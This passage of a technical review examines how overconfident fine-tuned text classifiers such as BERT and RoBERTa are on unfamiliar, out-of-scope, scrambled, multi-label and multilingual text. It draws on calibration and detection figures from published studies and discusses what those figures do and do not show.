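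Two training methods meant to make that classifier fairer introduced another kind of overconfidence. After ordinary training, the classifier gave no harmless comment that mentioned an identity group a toxicity probability above 0.99, but after training with the fairness methods, it did so for 1.5% to 4.3% of them. A platform that removed comments above that threshold without review would delete these harmless comments.

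There is less evidence on changes over time. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) tested models on social-media posts from a later period than their training data and found that performance fell most in hate speech detection. The proportion of hateful posts had also changed, which can affect accuracy by itself. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) calls the effect of such shifts on classification understudied. Calibration over time has received even less attention. A fall in accuracy doesn't establish overconfidence, because confidence on the later posts may have fallen too.

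## How confident are the models on text that fits none of their classes?

Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa often give text that fits none of their K classes a confidence far above 1/K, the value Kong and colleagues consider ideal. They are usually still less confident than on text that does fit, so a well-chosen confidence threshold can detect some of the text that doesn't. Detection works best when the text comes from an unrelated source, and worst when it comes from the same source as the training data.

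### Five unseen newsgroups

Kong and colleagues left five newsgroups out of BERT's training, then tested it on 1,699 posts from those groups, for which the ideal confidence is 0.07. They describe BERT's predictions on these posts as wrong yet overconfident, but they show the confidences only as a histogram and don't give an average.

The detection scores give a better idea of how confident the models are on such text. NBAUCC is the average F1, over a range of confidence thresholds, of a detector that flags every text below the threshold. It was published for ranges with upper limits of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Subtracting one result from another gives the approximate average F1 between two thresholds. In the table, the third column is as published and the last three are calculated. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

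| Training classes | Text that fits none of them | NBAUCC, thresholds up to 0.5 | Average F1, 0.5 to 0.7 | Average F1, 0.7 to 1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newsgroups | The other 5 newsgroups | 2.7 | 18 | 29 | 37 |
| 20 newsgroups | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 21.7 | 62 | 65 | 33 |
| 100 scientific fields | The other 34 fields | 23.1 | 58 | 57 | 41 |
| 134 scientific fields | News articles (AG News) | 49.8 | 76 | 64 | 45 |
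| 8 Yahoo topics | The other 2 topics | 8.4 | 45 | 45 | 33 |
| 10 Yahoo topics | Yelp reviews | 13.9 | 62 | 63 | 56 |

BERT scored only 2.7 on the unseen newsgroups, out of a possible 88 with 15 classes. If F1 kept rising between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, it was at most 18 at 0.5. BERT's average confidence on ordinary posts was about 0.97, so few of them can have had a confidence below 0.5. Together these figures mean that BERT gave at least 85% of the posts from unseen newsgroups a confidence above 0.5.

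BERT was about as bad at detecting its own mistakes on the 15 familiar newsgroups, where it scored 2.3. The classifier therefore gave wrong answers with high confidence on both familiar and unseen classes.

### Why the same source is harder

In all three datasets, BERT scored lower on held-out classes than on unrelated text, and Kong and colleagues call the first task much more challenging. The newsgroup dataset shows why, since the last five groups in its usual alphabetical order all discuss religion or politics, and the first fifteen include one on atheism. A post arguing about scripture contains many of the words that BERT learned to associate with the atheism group, and it has the same format and style as the training posts. A sentence from a film review has less in common with any newsgroup, so BERT has fewer clues that point strongly to one class.

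The comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because F1 depends on how much of the test set is unfamiliar. In the Yahoo tests, held-out topics made up 20% of one test set, and Yelp reviews made up 39% of the other. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 8.4 and 13.9. It can't explain the gap on newsgroups, where unfamiliar text made up 23% of the set with held-out groups and only 19% of the set with film reviews.

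The Web of Science scores are higher than the others for both kinds of unfamiliar text. The number of classes may contribute, since a classifier choosing among 134 fields can spread its probability over many plausible answers. But it isn't the only factor, because BERT did better on Yahoo's held-out classes than on those of the newsgroups, even though Yahoo has fewer topics.

### Better separation than older networks

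Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about pre-trained models. They trained classifiers on the sentiment of SST-2 film-review sentences, then compared confidence on test reviews with confidence on five unrelated collections not used in training. These were newsgroup posts, image captions, sentences from a translation dataset and sentence pairs from two inference datasets.

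The table gives results for six of their eleven models. FAR95 here is the share of film reviews the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar text.

| Model | Accuracy on film reviews (%) | Mean AUROC (%) | Mean FAR95 (%) | AUROC on newsgroup posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 54.2 | 88.4 | 17 |
| LSTM with word2vec vectors | 87.5 | 49.3 | 92.2 | 44 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe vectors | 84.8 | 72.5 | 63.1 | 64 |
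| BERT-base | 91.9 | 88.1 | 33.0 | 83 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.4 | 30.5 | 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 88.7 | 43.0 | 90 |

The bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, was more confident on a newsgroup post than on a film review about 83% of the time. Length may be the reason, because a model that adds up a weight for every word can give a long post an extreme score even if none of the words are about film.

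BERT and RoBERTa did much better, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher accuracy alone doesn't explain it. Among the older networks, the LSTM was more accurate than the convolutional network but much worse at detection, which supports their argument. They suggest that varied pre-training data and self-supervised training may both help, but they didn't test either explanation for detection.

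To catch 95% of the unfamiliar text, a system using BERT-base would still have to send a third of ordinary film reviews to a person. RoBERTa had a slightly better AUROC, but a system using it would have to send 43%, mainly because RoBERTa did poorly on image captions and translation sentences.

### How both results can be true

BERT was good at telling film-review sentences from 20 newsgroups posts, but it was overconfident on the film reviews, where the ideal confidence was 0.05. Its average F1 was 22 with confidence thresholds up to 0.5 and 62 with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. Many film-review sentences must therefore have had a confidence above most of the lower thresholds but below that of most newsgroup posts.

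The two papers also tested different cases. All five unfamiliar collections in Hendrycks and colleagues came from unrelated sources, a case that Kong and colleagues found easier than held-out newsgroups. On the held-out newsgroups, detection remained poor even at thresholds between 0.7 and 1, where the average F1 was 29, lower than a detector would get by flagging every post. A carefully chosen threshold very close to 1 might do better, but small errors in placing it would then matter a great deal.

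### Headlines and tweets

Older methods sometimes do at least as well as BERT. In *NoiER*, Jang and Lukasiewicz compared five fine-tuned models with naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the words in a text as independent evidence. They trained each model ten times on each of three datasets: news headlines labelled by topic, headlines labelled as real or fake news, and tweets about COVID-19 labelled by sentiment.

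To measure excess confidence, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. They averaged this divergence over familiar text and subtracted the average for unfamiliar text. A good classifier should have a large positive difference. The differences in the table are multiplied by 100, as in their results.

| Training data | Unfamiliar text | BERT: difference | Naive Bayes: difference | BERT: AUROC (%) | Naive Bayes: AUROC (%) |
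|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines by topic | COVID-19 tweets | 7.3 | 14.9 | 75.9 | 83.1 |
| Real or fake headlines | COVID-19 tweets | 0.6 | 1.4 | 58.1 | 52.1 |
| COVID-19 tweets | Both sets of headlines | −2.1 | 6.0 | 40.7 | 73.2 |

BERT trained to label headlines real or fake was almost as confident on tweets as on headlines. It classified the headlines almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.6. BERT trained on tweets was more confident on headlines than on tweets. Jang and Lukasiewicz call this failure "distribution collapse" and found similar results for all five pre-trained models they compared, which didn't include RoBERTa.

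The tweet classifier gives weaker evidence against BERT than the topic classifier does. A headline can also be positive, negative or neutral, so a confident sentiment label on one isn't necessarily wrong. Naive Bayes also learned little from the tweets, with an F1 of 37 against BERT's 83, so it is a poor alternative. On the topic task, naive Bayes came within three points of BERT's F1 and still detected the tweets more reliably.

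The learning rate could have made BERT's results worse. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained BERT at a rate of 0.0001, twice the highest rate in Kong and colleagues' paper. They used validation data to stop training early, but they don't report results for BERT at a lower rate. They trained only one of their five models, ERNIE 2.0, at a lower rate (0.000001), and it didn't detect unfamiliar text noticeably better than BERT on any of the three datasets.

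### Distance as an alternative to confidence

A detector can use the vector that the network computes for a text, instead of the classifier's probabilities, and measure how far it is from the vectors of the training texts. One method measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the vectors vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Another measures the distance to the k-th nearest training text. If the distance is large, the detector flags the text, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

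Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tried this with RoBERTa-base before any fine-tuning, using 20 newsgroups as familiar text and seven unrelated datasets as unfamiliar text. With a threshold that accepted 95% of newsgroup posts, detectors using either kind of distance flagged every text in six of the datasets, to the published precision, and all but 1% to 2% of the film reviews in the seventh. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis detector missed 9% to 29% of the unfamiliar texts, depending on the dataset.

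Without fine-tuning, though, RoBERTa assigned only 5% of the posts to the right newsgroup, which is chance for 20 classes. When only a new output layer was trained and the rest of the network was left unchanged, the best reported accuracy was 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A developer would therefore need the original network to detect unfamiliar text and a fine-tuned copy to classify the rest.

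The method also fails on held-out classes from the same source. When Uppaal and colleagues split news stories into known and unknown classes, the network without fine-tuning missed 85% to 94% of the unknown stories, and fine-tuning reduced this to about 47%. Before fine-tuning, the network's vectors mostly separate sources. Fine-tuning makes them separate the known classes, which makes new classes from the same source easier to detect and text from other sources harder to detect.

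Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same trade-off on eight pairs of datasets, repeating each test with five random seeds. Four pairs tested unseen classes, two with news categories and two with requests to a virtual assistant. The other four changed the source but kept the classes, as when a classifier trained on short film reviews receives long ones. In the table, "missed" is the share of unfamiliar text that passes when 95% of familiar text passes.

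| Detector, using RoBERTa-base | Unseen classes: AUROC (%) | Unseen classes: missed (%) | New source: AUROC (%) | New source: missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after fine-tuning | 77.8 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 88.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance after fine-tuning | 88.5 | 33.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning | 74.2 | 70.7 | 93.3 | 29.9 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of text from the known classes, filtering by the model's confidence still accepts more than half of the text from unseen classes. Filtering by distance, measured in the fine-tuned network, reduces that to a third. The fine-tuned network therefore contains information about unfamiliar text that its confidence doesn't reflect.

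The classes still apply to the new text in the right-hand columns, so those columns don't measure overconfidence. A detector that flags all of this text may send people thousands of messages that the classifier would have handled correctly. Chen, Yang and colleagues defend flagging it all when mistakes would be serious, because accuracy often drops when the source of the text changes.

### Requests that an assistant can't handle

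Intent classification is the task of identifying which of a virtual assistant's functions a user wants. A banking assistant, for example, might recognize requests to check a balance or report a lost card. Users also ask for things the assistant can't do, and if it matches such a request to one of its functions with high confidence, it can start an action that nobody requested.

The CLINC150 dataset was designed to test this. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) describes it as having 150 intents in ten domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests that match none of the intents. The standard split uses 200 of those requests for training and validation and the other 1,000 for testing. With 150 intents, the ideal confidence on an out-of-scope request would be below 0.01.

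Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They found that BERT was among the better models at recognizing supported intents, but every method they tried, including BERT, struggled to identify out-of-scope requests. Training on more out-of-scope examples tended to help, but they note that these are expensive and difficult to produce. Developers also can't list everything users might ask for.

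Results from real customer requests look no better. *HINT3* (2020) tested BERT and several intent-detection systems on data that included questions to a mattress seller. Every system except LUIS gave high confidence to a substantial share of the out-of-scope questions, and LUIS was less accurate on in-scope questions. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.1, so that the systems rejected hardly any questions, their in-scope accuracy was well below the 90% or more they had reached on CLINC150. *HINT3* attributes the high confidence to misleading patterns in the training questions. For example, if most training questions that mention a price belong to one intent, a model may assign that intent to any new question that mentions a price.

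Another way to run the test is to hide some of the supported intents during training. The 2024 paper on dual encoding keeps 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and repeats each experiment five times. Hidden intents are often closer to the remaining ones than a random out-of-scope request is. CLINC150 can also be a very easy test if the classifier was trained on other data. When Uppaal and colleagues used it as the unfamiliar text in a test with the newsgroups, RoBERTa without fine-tuning detected all of it. Results on CLINC150 are therefore comparable only if the training classes are the same.

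More recent work has tried large language models on the difficult version, where unsupported requests come from the same domain as the supported ones. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, none of them fine-tuned, on three public and three private datasets. They propose a hybrid of a smaller classifier, which is accurate on supported requests, and a large language model, which helps recognize unsupported ones. They report that the hybrid costs less to run and still performs well with smaller language models. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested, so the balance between the classifier and the language model may have shifted.

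### Confidence on scrambled text

Text can also fit no class because it makes no sense. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for three epochs on five datasets, then garbled the validation texts in nine ways. In tasks that compare two texts, they garbled only one of the two.

Four of the methods rearrange words by sorting them alphabetically, reversing their order, shuffling them so that no two original neighbours stay together, or replacing one text in a pair with a sorted copy of the other. Four more use the gradient of the loss to estimate each token's importance to the prediction. Three of these drop the less important half of the tokens, replace them with random tokens, or replace them with copies of an important one. The fourth replaces one text in a pair with the most important token from the other. The last method uses an old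 type of translation system, trained on examples of a single class, to produce ungrammatical text full of phrases typical of that class.

To check that the results were meaningless, Gupta and colleagues showed crowd workers 900 of them mixed with 900 normal sentences. A majority of three workers judged about 95% of the rearranged sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the normal ones. For the translation system's output, the figure was 80%.

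| Dataset | Accuracy, normal text (%) | Confidence, normal text (%) | Confidence, spoiled text (%) | Same prediction after sorting (%) | Same prediction after random replacement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 87.3 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 79.1 | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| SNLI (inference) | 90.9 | 98.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 51.9 | 33.3 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 90.7 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 88.3 | 69.9 | 50.0 |
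| MRPC (paraphrase) | 89.5 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 50.0 |

RoBERTa usually kept its original answer, and its average confidence barely fell on three of the five datasets. For one film review in the paper, which calls a sequel "a by-the-numbers effort", sorting all the words alphabetically lowered the probability of a negative label only from 99.96% to 99.92%.

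Other models behaved similarly. On MNLI, BERT-base kept its prediction 67% of the time and RoBERTa-base 72%, averaged over the different kinds of spoiling. The larger version of each did slightly worse. ESIM, one of the older networks in Desai and Durrett's comparison, kept its prediction 74% of the time even though it reads words in order.

RoBERTa was unusually overconfident in this study even on normal text. On SNLI its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 7.5 points, while Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa had an ECE of 1.9 at nearly the same accuracy. Gupta and colleagues fitted a temperature of 3.21, compared with 1.16 for Desai and Durrett's SNLI model. Some of the near-certainty on spoiled text therefore probably comes from how this particular RoBERTa was trained.

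### Did better calibration help?

Gupta and colleagues tried three standard corrections on MNLI. Label smoothing reduced ECE from 11 to 6 points, and temperature scaling reduced it to 9. Focal loss, which gives less weight to training examples that the model already gets right, reduced it to 5. The models kept their original predictions on rearranged text about as often as before, between 80% and 82% of the time. They conclude that calibration doesn't improve how models respond to invalid text.

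That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because they measured only whether the prediction stayed the same. Temperature scaling never changes which class comes first, so it couldn't have affected this measure. (The published figures with and without it differ by up to 1.5 points, which is unexplained.) Temperature scaling does change confidence. A temperature of 3.21 lowers a three-class prediction from 0.95 to 0.61, assuming the other two classes share the rest equally. They don't report average confidence on spoiled text after any of the corrections.

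In a more informative experiment, they applied temperature scaling, which lowers confidence overall, and then chose the threshold that caught the most spoiled text without lowering accuracy on held-out normal text by more than three points. It caught 58% of the spoiled texts in MNLI and 55% in SNLI, but only 29% in QQP, 37% in MRPC and 36% in SST-2.

Temperature scaling also increased ECE on SST-2, from 5 to 24 points. RoBERTa was wrong on only 6% of those reviews, so overconfidence could account for at most 6 of the 24 points. Most of the increase must have come from underconfidence, which suggests that the temperature was far too high for that dataset.

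### Can a scrambled sentence still be evidence?

Gupta and colleagues assume that a spoiled text has no correct label, so the ideal confidence is 1/K. One objection is that scrambling a sentence doesn't remove all the evidence for its label. A sorted film review still contains "dull" or "wonderful" if the original did, and a reader could reasonably guess the reviewer's opinion from that.

A review can still contain evidence of its opinion after its words are sorted. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model that was right on 80.6% of SST-2 reviews. Because the model ignores word order, it gives a sorted review the same label as the original. If the original opinion counts as the correct label, a calibrated version of that model should report an average confidence of about 0.81 on sorted reviews, well above the 0.50 that Gupta and colleagues treat as ideal.

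They also trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences. On normal MNLI sentences, it reached about 97% of the accuracy of a normally trained model. They interpret this as a sign that models rely on the wrong kind of evidence. It also shows that the words, even without their order, give a good deal of information about the label in these datasets.

The human results, however, suggest that spoiled texts contain little evidence of their original class. Crowd workers correctly classified 35% of the spoiled MNLI examples and 49% of the spoiled SST-2 examples, both close to chance, compared with 77% and 83% of the normal ones. But these figures don't show that a sorted film review contains no such evidence, because they combine all the kinds of spoiling, including ones that leave very little of the original, and because people may be poor at using the evidence in a jumbled list of words.

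Even if the objection is right, RoBERTa was too confident on sorted SST-2 reviews. It gave the same answer as on the original reviews 83.3% of the time, and 94.0% of its original answers were correct, so its accuracy on the sorted reviews, judged by the original labels, was between 77% and 89%. Its average confidence was 99.3%, which is 10 to 22 percentage points too high.

The objection is weaker for inference and paraphrase, because these tasks depend on how two texts relate. In one example, Gupta and colleagues replaced the second of two questions about posting on Quora with the fragment "ora". RoBERTa labelled the pair a paraphrase with a probability of 99.98%. It did the same for 98.9% of the Quora pairs altered this way, with an average confidence of 99.9%. The fragment links both texts to Quora, but it isn't a question, so it can't mean the same as the first question.

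## Has it been found in multi-label, multilingual and specialised tasks?

The evidence for overconfidence outside single-label English tasks varies in strength. In multilingual emotion classification, two fine-tuned encoders had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 13 points on familiar datasets and about 20 on others. The correction they needed shows that they were overconfident. Researchers have also found large calibration errors in multi-label tasks such as medical coding, but the published figures don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. An encoder trained on machine-labelled messages was overconfident when the labels were clean and underconfident when some were wrong.

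### Why rare labels distort ECE

A multi-label classifier can give one text several labels or none. An article about a strike at a copper mine, for instance, might belong under both metals and labour disputes. Softmax doesn't suit this task because its probabilities always add up to 1, so BERT classifiers usually compute a separate probability for each label k from its logit:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

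The classifier assigns each label whose probability is at least 0.5. It is overconfident when it gives too high a probability to a label it assigns or too low a probability to one it leaves out.

Most labels don't apply to most texts, and this can hide large errors. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 articles for the label "metals".

| Articles | Probability of "metals" | Share that are about metals | Gap (points) |
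|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 25 |

When the classifier assigns the label, it is overconfident by 25 points. But the ordinary ECE for this label is only 1.25 points, because the 950 easy rejections make up 95% of the 1,000 articles it averages over. Equal-mass bins don't help, because with ten bins of 100 articles, all 50 assignments fall in the last bin along with 50 rejections, and the ECE is again 1.25 points.

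*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* describes another problem, which affects equal-width bins. A rare label receives few high probabilities, and these are scattered over several bins. On a development set of 2,315 news articles, 73% of the non-empty bins held ten predictions or fewer, too few for a reliable estimate. On a test set of 781,261 articles, only 1.3% of the bins were that small, so the problem nearly disappears with enough data.

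Some earlier researchers pooled the predictions for all labels before binning them, but then overconfidence on one label can offset underconfidence on another. Another option is to judge the whole set of labels at once, but this doesn't work when there are thousands of them. A classifier that assigned a probability of 0.99 to the right decision on each of 8,930 labels would assign a probability of about 10⁻³⁹ to the complete correct set.

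### Separate bins for assigned and rejected labels

The team's solution is to treat each label separately and divide its predictions into two groups, one for texts that receive the label and one for texts that don't. Each group normally gets five bins of about equal size, with at least five predictions in each. A label with fewer than ten assignments gets one bin per group, and a label that the classifier never assigns gets ten bins of rejections. The multi-label error is then a plain average, first over a label's bins and then over the K labels:

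ECE_ML = (1/K) Σₖ (1/Mₖ) Σₘ |acc(Bₖₘ) − p̄(Bₖₘ)|

Here Mₖ is the number of bins for label k, acc is the share of texts in a bin that have the label, and p̄ is the average probability the classifier gave the label for those texts.

In the metals example, the five rejection bins have no gap and the five assignment bins have an average gap of 25 points, so the error is 12.5 points instead of 1.25. When the rejections are well calibrated, as they usually are, the gap for assigned labels is about twice the reported error. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the ECE of a single-label classifier.

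The team tried nine combinations of bin count and minimum bin size, and the models ranked in the same order on news topics with all nine.

### News topics

The first test used RCV1, a collection of news articles covering 103 topics, with about three per article. The team trained BERT on roughly 21,000 articles and averaged five runs. To help the model with rare topics, they also tried methods such as giving more weight in the loss to labels that apply, and oversampling, which repeats articles with rare topics. They tested focal loss as well.

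The table shows the multi-label error in points. Frequent topics have at least 1,000 training articles and rare ones have fewer than 100. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all topics.

| Training method | Macro-F1 (%) | All topics | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 67.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Double weight for labels that apply | 68.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
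| Extra weight by rarity | 67.2 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Oversampling | 68.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Oversampling and doubling the weight on articles where a topic applies both improved classification slightly but made calibration worse. Weighting has this effect because it raises the probability that minimizes the loss. If a topic applies to half of a group of similar articles, the standard loss is lowest at a probability of 0.5. With double weight on the articles where it applies, the loss is lowest at 0.67, which is too high.

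The team also compared BERT with two large language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, on 5,000 of the test articles. They measured confidence either by taking the probability of a label's first token or by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1. Without examples, the language models had errors of 20 to 28 points. When the prompt included similar training articles with their labels, the errors fell to between 8.0 and 9.8, compared with 6.7 for BERT with focal loss.

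BERT's advantage in calibration is less certain than its advantage in speed. On the development set, Llama with examples had a lower calibration error (7.1) than BERT with focal loss (8.8). However, the team had used that set to tune the search for examples, and each language-model result comes from a single run. Llama with examples took about 29 seconds per article, while a fine-tuned classifier built on BERT took 3 milliseconds on the same hardware.

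### Medical codes

MIMIC-III is a much harder test, in which a classifier assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes. There are 8,930 codes, and a note has about 16 on average. The team fine-tuned BiomedBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on biomedical text, but it can process only part of a long note. They also tested PLM-ICD, which uses the same encoder but splits the note into chunks and weighs their content separately for each code.

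| Model | Loss | Micro-F1 (%) | All codes | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedBERT | Standard | 40.3 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| BiomedBERT | Focal | 40.4 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| PLM-ICD | Standard | 51.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| PLM-ICD | Focal | 53.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

(Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all codes before computing F1.)

The overall error of 3.8 points for BiomedBERT is misleadingly low. About 89% of the codes are rare, and the classifier never assigns many of them. A probability near zero is almost always right for a code that appears in one note out of thousands, so these codes lower the average. On codes with at least 100 training notes, the errors were 14 to 16 points. PLM-ICD shows the same distortion. Its errors are lower than BiomedBERT's on frequent and medium codes, but its overall error is higher, probably because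 it assigns more of the rare codes, which reveals its errors on them.

Label frequency therefore still has some effect on the new metric when thousands of labels go unused. A hospital deciding which automatic codes to check would need to know the error for each code, or at least for each frequency group.

Weighting by rarity worsened results on news topics, but it did far more damage to the medical classifier. Under one version of this method, a code that appears once in 45,336 training notes gets a weight of about 22,700. The resulting model gave every code it assigned a probability of at least 0.5, but about 0.2% of those codes were correct on the development set. This extreme overconfidence was caused by the weighting rather than by standard fine-tuning.

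### Too confident or not confident enough?

The published multi-label errors for standard training are unsigned, like ordinary ECE, so they don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. BiomedBERT's results still suggest overconfidence on the medical codes. It gave every code it assigned a probability of at least 0.5, and about 57% of those codes were correct. Its average confidence on assigned codes could therefore be at most about 7 points too low, which is half of the 14.4-point error on frequent codes. This comparison is rough because the 57% pools all assignments, while the 14.4 points is an average over codes.

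The other sign of overconfidence is that focal loss, which discourages probabilities close to 0 or 1, reduced the error on frequent codes from 14.4 to 11.7. Neither result is conclusive. The evidence of overconfidence is clearer for the twelve mental-health encoders mentioned earlier, whose temperatures were all above 1.

### Emotions in five languages

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, tested classifiers on ten collections of social-media texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Every text had one of four labels: joy, sadness, anger or fear.

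Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Both had already been adapted to emotion tasks. One, from the company tabularisai, had been trained on synthetic text in 23 languages, and the other, XLM-EMO, on real datasets in 19 languages. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each encoder on every suitable dataset with three random seeds, then tested it on that dataset and on the others.

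They compared the encoders with two general language models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, and with decision models, which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. None of these systems was trained on the ten datasets. The table gives average ECE in points, computed with 15 bins.

| System | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| tabularisai, same dataset | 12.9 | 4.7 |
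| XLM-EMO, same dataset | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| tabularisai, other datasets | 22.6 | 5.9 |
| XLM-EMO, other datasets | 19.5 | 5.9 |
| Jev (decision model) | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI Decisions (decision model) | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Strands Decider 2B (decision model) | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.4 | 4.6 |

The encoders were overconfident, with fitted temperatures averaging 2.8. A temperature of 2.8 would lower a four-class confidence of 0.95 to about 0.59 if the other classes shared the rest equally. The fitted temperatures for Jev and OpenAI Decisions were about 1.4. Strands Decider was slightly underconfident, with an average temperature of 0.8. Some of the remaining ECE in every row is probably noise, because the smallest test set has only 163 texts.

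After temperature scaling, the encoders were about as well calibrated as the decision models on their own datasets. On other datasets, the decision models were still better calibrated in five of six comparisons. But Piccolo and colleagues fitted these temperatures on labelled halves of the test sets. When they fitted the temperature on the original dataset instead, the encoders' ECE on other datasets fell only to 12.0 and 10.1 points, still higher than that of the uncorrected decision models.

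The loss gave rare emotions extra weight, up to 147 times for fear in one German dataset, which could have explained the poor calibration. Piccolo and colleagues removed the effect of weighting by dividing each probability by its class weight and rescaling, but calibration didn't improve. This makes weighting a less likely explanation, although the models were still trained with weights. The training conditions resembled those of the overconfident newsgroup classifiers, with up to 20 epochs and only 1,305 to 4,257 training texts in nine of the ten datasets.

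These results don't show that a change of language causes overconfidence, because moving to another dataset could also change the platform and the annotation rules. The accuracy results suggest that language matters less than either of these. Having training data in the same language as the test set made no difference to XLM-EMO's F1, and the best training data often came from the same collection in another language.

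*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* discusses disagreement between readers, a general objection to calibration metrics, as a limitation. Suppose 60 of 100 people read a message as angry and the dataset keeps only the majority label. A classifier that assigns anger a probability of 0.60 matches the readers' split exactly, but over many such messages it would count as underconfident. The encoders were overconfident, so this effect can't explain their results.

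### An encoder trained on machine-labelled messages

Companies increasingly ask a large language model to write or label their training data. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, two researchers at Intel tested how such data affects Laya, a classifier that picks one of several named answers to a question about a message. Its encoder is ModernBERT-large, a newer masked language model. Laya could already answer such questions before the study and got 69.4% of the test items right.

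A language model wrote messages to fit each answer, and a second pass removed those for which the model chose a different answer, leaving 2,818 training rows. The 1,065 test items came from the same process, so the experiment covers only in-distribution text.

The first seven rows of the table show results after the normal four epochs of training, and the last two show results after longer training on the same small sets. The last column gives the ECE as a share of the error rate.

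| Rows | Epochs | Weight updates | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3 | 6.7 | 26% |
| 281 | 4 | 16 | 74.6 | 9.6 | 38% |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 79.8 | 4.1 | 20% |
| 987 | 4 | 56 | 82.7 | 5.2 | 30% |
| 1,413 | 4 | 80 | 84.8 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 2,108 | 4 | 120 | 87.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9 | 7.0 | 53% |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2 | 20.6 | 87% |
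| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6 | 13.1 | 68% |

More data made Laya more accurate but didn't steadily reduce its ECE, and it stayed overconfident throughout. From 564 rows upward, ECE grew as a share of the error rate, so its confidence scores accounted for a smaller share of its mistakes even as it made fewer of them.

Of the runs here, the longer ones come closest to the direct test missing from the two 2020 papers. After about 160 updates, ECE was 20.6 points for the model trained on 143 rows and 7.0 for the one trained on 2,818. Repeating the same few rows therefore seems to matter more than the number of updates, though there was only one run at each size.

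The Intel researchers also trained logistic regression on the same rows, using short sequences of words and characters as features. When trained on all the data, it had an ECE of 15.9 points, which exceeded its error rate of 14.1%, so some of that ECE must be underconfidence. This is a further reason not to share Fonseca and colleagues' assumption that logistic regression is a well-calibrated baseline.

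### Wrong labels and underconfidence

The Intel researchers then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones but left the test labels unchanged. In most runs, they chose the wrong labels at random. In one, they used the label that Laya was most likely to confuse with the right one.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
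| None | 86.9 | 93.5 | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, random | 86.7 | 82.1 | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, random | 83.5 | 71.2 | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, random | 78.1 | 53.8 | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20%, easily confused | 79.4 | 72.2 | −7.2 | 8.9 |

Laya became underconfident in all four runs with wrong labels. With 10% random label errors, its ECE was almost the same as with clean labels, so ECE alone would not have shown the change from overconfidence to underconfidence.

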